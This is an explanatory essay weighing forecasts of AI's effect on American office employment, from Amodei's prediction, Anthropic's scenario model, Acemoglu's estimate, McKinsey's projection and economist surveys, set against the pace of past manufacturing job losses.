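Projections are weaker evidence than employment records because each one multiplies together guesses about what AI will be able to do, how quickly employers will adopt it, how much more customers will buy at lower prices, and where people who lose their work will go. If the true value of each of these four numbers could be half or double the guess, the correct projection could be anywhere from a sixteenth to sixteen times the published figure.

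### Amodei's prediction and his own economists

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that he and others expect models to match people at more and more tasks while governments and the public pay little attention. Then, almost overnight, business leaders would see the savings, stop opening new posts or replacing people who leave, and finally replace workers with software.

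The account's claims about what AI can do have held up well. The share of freelance projects that AI agents complete acceptably rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months. But the speed of adoption is a guess, and the account does not consider whether cheaper services would bring in more customers.

The two numbers are also hard to reconcile. About 167 million Americans are working or looking for work, so unemployment of 20 percent would mean roughly 27 million more people out of work than in November 2026. The Burning Glass Institute counts only 31.9 million white-collar jobs. If half of those jobs disappeared, including senior ones, and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would reach about 14 percent. Reaching the top of Amodei's range would therefore require heavy losses well beyond entry-level office work.

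Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, draws a more hopeful lesson from history, and has written that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable. That may be true, but later prosperity does little for the workers who lose their jobs. Many telephone operators fared poorly after their work was automated, although the workers who came after them did fine.

Amodei's position has shifted, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. In May 2026 Amodei suggested that if AI does 90 percent of a job, the other 10 percent expands to fill everyone's time. That would require customers to buy ten times as much. A month later Amodei said lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

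In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that the company's research showed no significant effect of AI on the American job market so far. He expects no noticeable AI-driven rise in unemployment over the next year. This doesn't yet refute Amodei, whose deadline is May 2030. McCrory's main test compares unemployment among workers whose tasks people often hand to Claude with unemployment among other workers, so it would miss a graduate who never got an office job and now works in a shop. McCrory also points out that Claude doesn't do every task in any occupation, but a firm can employ fewer people long before AI does every task. In the invoice example, AI took over 40 percent of the hours, and 28 percent of the jobs disappeared when demand barely responded.

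McCrory also helped develop a model that includes a scenario close to Amodei's prediction. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI automates a growing share of cognitive work, which raises productivity and forces displaced workers to look for jobs in other occupations. The table shows the results for 2030, mostly as reported in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

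| Scenario | Share of tasks AI does | Effect on GDP | Unemployment rate | White-collar jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | Up 0.1 points | Little change |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 4.6% | About −4% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | +32% | Nearly 12% | More than −20% |

A loss of 4 percent in about four years is roughly the pace at which bookkeeping jobs disappeared between 1980 and 2018. A loss of more than 20 percent would exceed the roughly 19 percent of jobs that American manufacturing lost in its worst four years, from early 2006 to early 2010. In the extreme case, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent but the economy is a third larger, so workers together earn about what they would have earned without AI.

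Anthropic gives no odds for the three scenarios. The model also leaves out recessions and the possibility that laid-off workers spend less, causing more layoffs. This is a serious omission because American factories lost most of their jobs in and around recessions. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two should show how fast AI is improving and spreading.

### Acemoglu's low estimate

People who expect AI to change little often cite Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which estimates productivity gains rather than job losses. Acemoglu started with the roughly 20 percent of work that is exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23 percent of that within ten years, which is 4.6 percent of all work. He then assumed that AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27 percent and that labour makes up 57 percent of total costs. Multiplying these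 figures gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade, or 0.55 percent after allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) puts newer numbers into the same formula and gets 20 percent, about 28 times Acemoglu's estimate. The result is higher because the paper drops the 23 percent, in effect assuming that firms automate every exposed task, and replaces the 27 percent saving with a productivity gain of 175 percent. The second change looks like a mistake, because no task can become more than 100 percent cheaper. A 175 percent productivity gain cuts the labour cost of each task by 64 percent, and using that figure in the formula gives about 7 percent. That is still ten times Acemoglu's estimate, and most of the remaining gap depends on how many exposed tasks firms automate.

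*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper sets aside the most important effect of AI, which is speeding up research. This is a fair criticism of a forecast for the whole economy, but it matters less for accounts clerks, who could lose their jobs whether or not AI speeds up research.

Acemoglu has changed his view only a little. In a July 2026 essay, translated by the Chinese website 虎嗅网 as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he still expects that AI will be able to fully take over less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years. A revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites an October 2026 interview in which he accepted that AI agents had arrived sooner than expected, but said that firms were still slow to adopt them.

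Even this low estimate isn't very comforting for office workers. If jobs disappeared in proportion to the tasks automated, automating 4.6 percent of work would eliminate about 7 million American jobs. Acemoglu doesn't make that conversion, and firms would probably keep many of those people. But according to the theory, workers fare worst when automation brings small savings across many tasks.

### McKinsey's range and the economists' surveys

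The most detailed recent projection is *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), which the consultancy McKinsey published in September. *Workforce in motion* estimates that about 11 million American workers, some 7 percent of employees, may need to change occupation over the next decade. The range is 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast firms adopt automation and how much that reduces their need for labour. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and reorganising workforces, so it has an interest in a figure that is large but manageable.

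The 11 million is the difference between the more than 40 million jobs that economic growth adds and the work that automation removes, equal to about 36 million jobs. If growth added only 30 million, the country would be 6 million jobs short. Some of the 40 million are kinds of jobs that don't exist yet, which McKinsey expects because earlier technologies also created new occupations.

Changing occupation would be hard for many of the 11 million. Only one in seven could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining, and almost half face large skill gaps, lower pay or a need for new credentials. About 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

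Economists as a group expect milder effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with AI specialists, experienced forecasters and members of the public. The economists gave AI a 14 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, meaning that it could outperform customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers while matching their current cost and reliability. Even if progress were that fast, the median economist expected unemployment of only about 6 percent in 2030, and a white-collar share of the labour force no lower than today's 20 percent.

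The economists did expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall, to 59.3 percent in 2030 under rapid progress, compared with 61.5 percent under slow progress. The difference is about 6 million people. They would not count as unemployed, which is one reason the forecast is so much less alarming than Amodei's. The economists also ranked occupations by expected job growth, and office clerks came near the bottom, along with machine operators and assemblers.

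Those surveyed disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Some of their answers are probably already out of date. The economists put a 39 percent chance on "slow" progress, in which AI can handle half of day-long freelance programming jobs by 2030, and the freelance results from November 2026 suggest that AI is close to that level.

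Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, surveyed over 100 economists and labour experts. Of these, 52 percent expected AI to hold back employment at least mildly over the next year, while 35 percent expected a net gain. More of them expected downward pressure on graduates' pay (57 percent) than on the pay of workers without degrees (34 percent).

### Office jobs at the factory rate

Manufacturing lost a third of its jobs between 2000 and early 2010, or about 4 percent a year. For comparison with the projections above, the table shows what would happen if the same rate applied to the 18.5 million office and administrative support jobs counted in 2023, and to the 34.7 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI. Many workers are in both groups.

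| Group | Jobs at the start | Lost in the first year | Lost in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 18.5 million | 0.7 million | 6.2 million |
| Most AI-exposed quarter of workers | 34.7 million | 1.4 million | 11.6 million |

McKinsey's central figure of 11 million is roughly the number of jobs the wider group would lose at the rate factories lost them, though it also includes shop and transport workers.

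Office job losses have so far been much smaller than projected. Employment in office and administrative support shrank by a little under 1 percent a year between 2000 and 2023. According to the investment site Post Labor Investing, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has flagged 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, as exposed to AI. Their employment fell 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew 0.8 percent. Excluding medical secretaries, who benefit from growing demand for health care, the decline was 1.6 percent.

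Even the factory rate looks small next to normal turnover. American employers end about 30 million jobs a year through layoffs and closures, so 1.4 million more would add less than 5 percent. They also hire about 3.4 percent of their workforce every month, mostly to replace people who leave. Office workers probably change jobs less often than restaurant staff. If a fifth of them leave each year, an employer could shrink its office staff by 4 percent a year without dismissing anyone, by replacing only four of every five who leave.

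But turnover didn't protect factory workers. More than 2 percent of manufacturing employees leave every month even now, so in principle the industry could have shrunk by a third in ten years just by hiring less. Instead many plants closed, and their workers lost their jobs whether or not they had planned to leave. Turnover helps only if the cuts are spread evenly over employers and years. Office job losses may be spread more evenly, since AI lowers costs for firms that stay open, but a call centre that loses its only client could close just as a furniture plant would.

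### Why it could go faster or slower

Office software can spread faster than factory robots or Chinese imports did, because it doesn't require installing machinery or building plants. A bank can switch on a new system in every branch in the same week. When the supplier releases a better model, all its customers can have it at once, whereas a welding robot from 1995 did not improve with use. Hiring freezes can also cut jobs quickly. If a fifth of office workers leave each year, a complete freeze would cut office staff by a fifth in one year, five times the rate of factory job losses.

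On the other side, Acemoglu notes in his essay that the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking had reached 95 percent accuracy by 1997. Consumers got little from it for the next twenty years because of company takeovers, compatibility problems and a poor choice of market. The economists in Karger's survey made similar arguments, citing electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity noticeably.

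Dictation is a rather weak comparison, because American workers already spend 4 to 6 percent of their hours using generative AI, less than four years after ChatGPT came out. The histories of electricity and AT&T's switchboards suggest that reorganising work around a new tool takes much longer than buying it. Liability will slow some of the automation, since a person must still take responsibility for work such as audits. Shortages of chips, power and data centres, which the surveyed economists also mentioned, will slow it too, because software that replaces millions of clerks needs computing capacity.

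Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that there is little sign of wide adoption outside programming, and that employment in customer service has barely changed. This slightly understates the change, since the number of American customer service representatives has fallen by nearly 4 percent since 2023, and call-centre employment worldwide is shrinking faster than before. Still, Axios reported in May 2025 that many people expected the change to come gradually and then suddenly, perhaps in 2026, and so far it has only been gradual.

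### The middle of the pay ranking

The projections differ on who would lose their jobs. McKinsey expects more than 70 percent of the declining employment to be in the bottom two-fifths of the pay ranking, mostly in office support, shops and transport, and about 60 percent of the growing employment to be in the top two-fifths. That would continue the recent American pattern, in which low-paid jobs decline too, and many office clerks would lose jobs in the bottom half of the ranking with few easy ways to move into better-paid work. Liu and colleagues expect occupations with average levels of education to shrink most. The workers the Economic Innovation Group classes as exposed, and those the Tufts centre classes as endangered, are mostly well paid.

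Part of this comes from where each projection places clerks, who earn less than most office workers but often more than the shop assistants and carers they might become. Projections that use a single "white-collar" category, including Anthropic's scenarios and the survey of economists, don't separate clerks from other office workers. The white-collar share could stay stable even with a million fewer clerks and a million more managers.

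Anthropic's model also excludes advances in robotics, so it treats the manual jobs that displaced office workers might move into as safe. None of these headline figures includes what former office workers would earn in their next jobs, though lower pay in later jobs was most of the damage for the displaced Pennsylvania factory workers.
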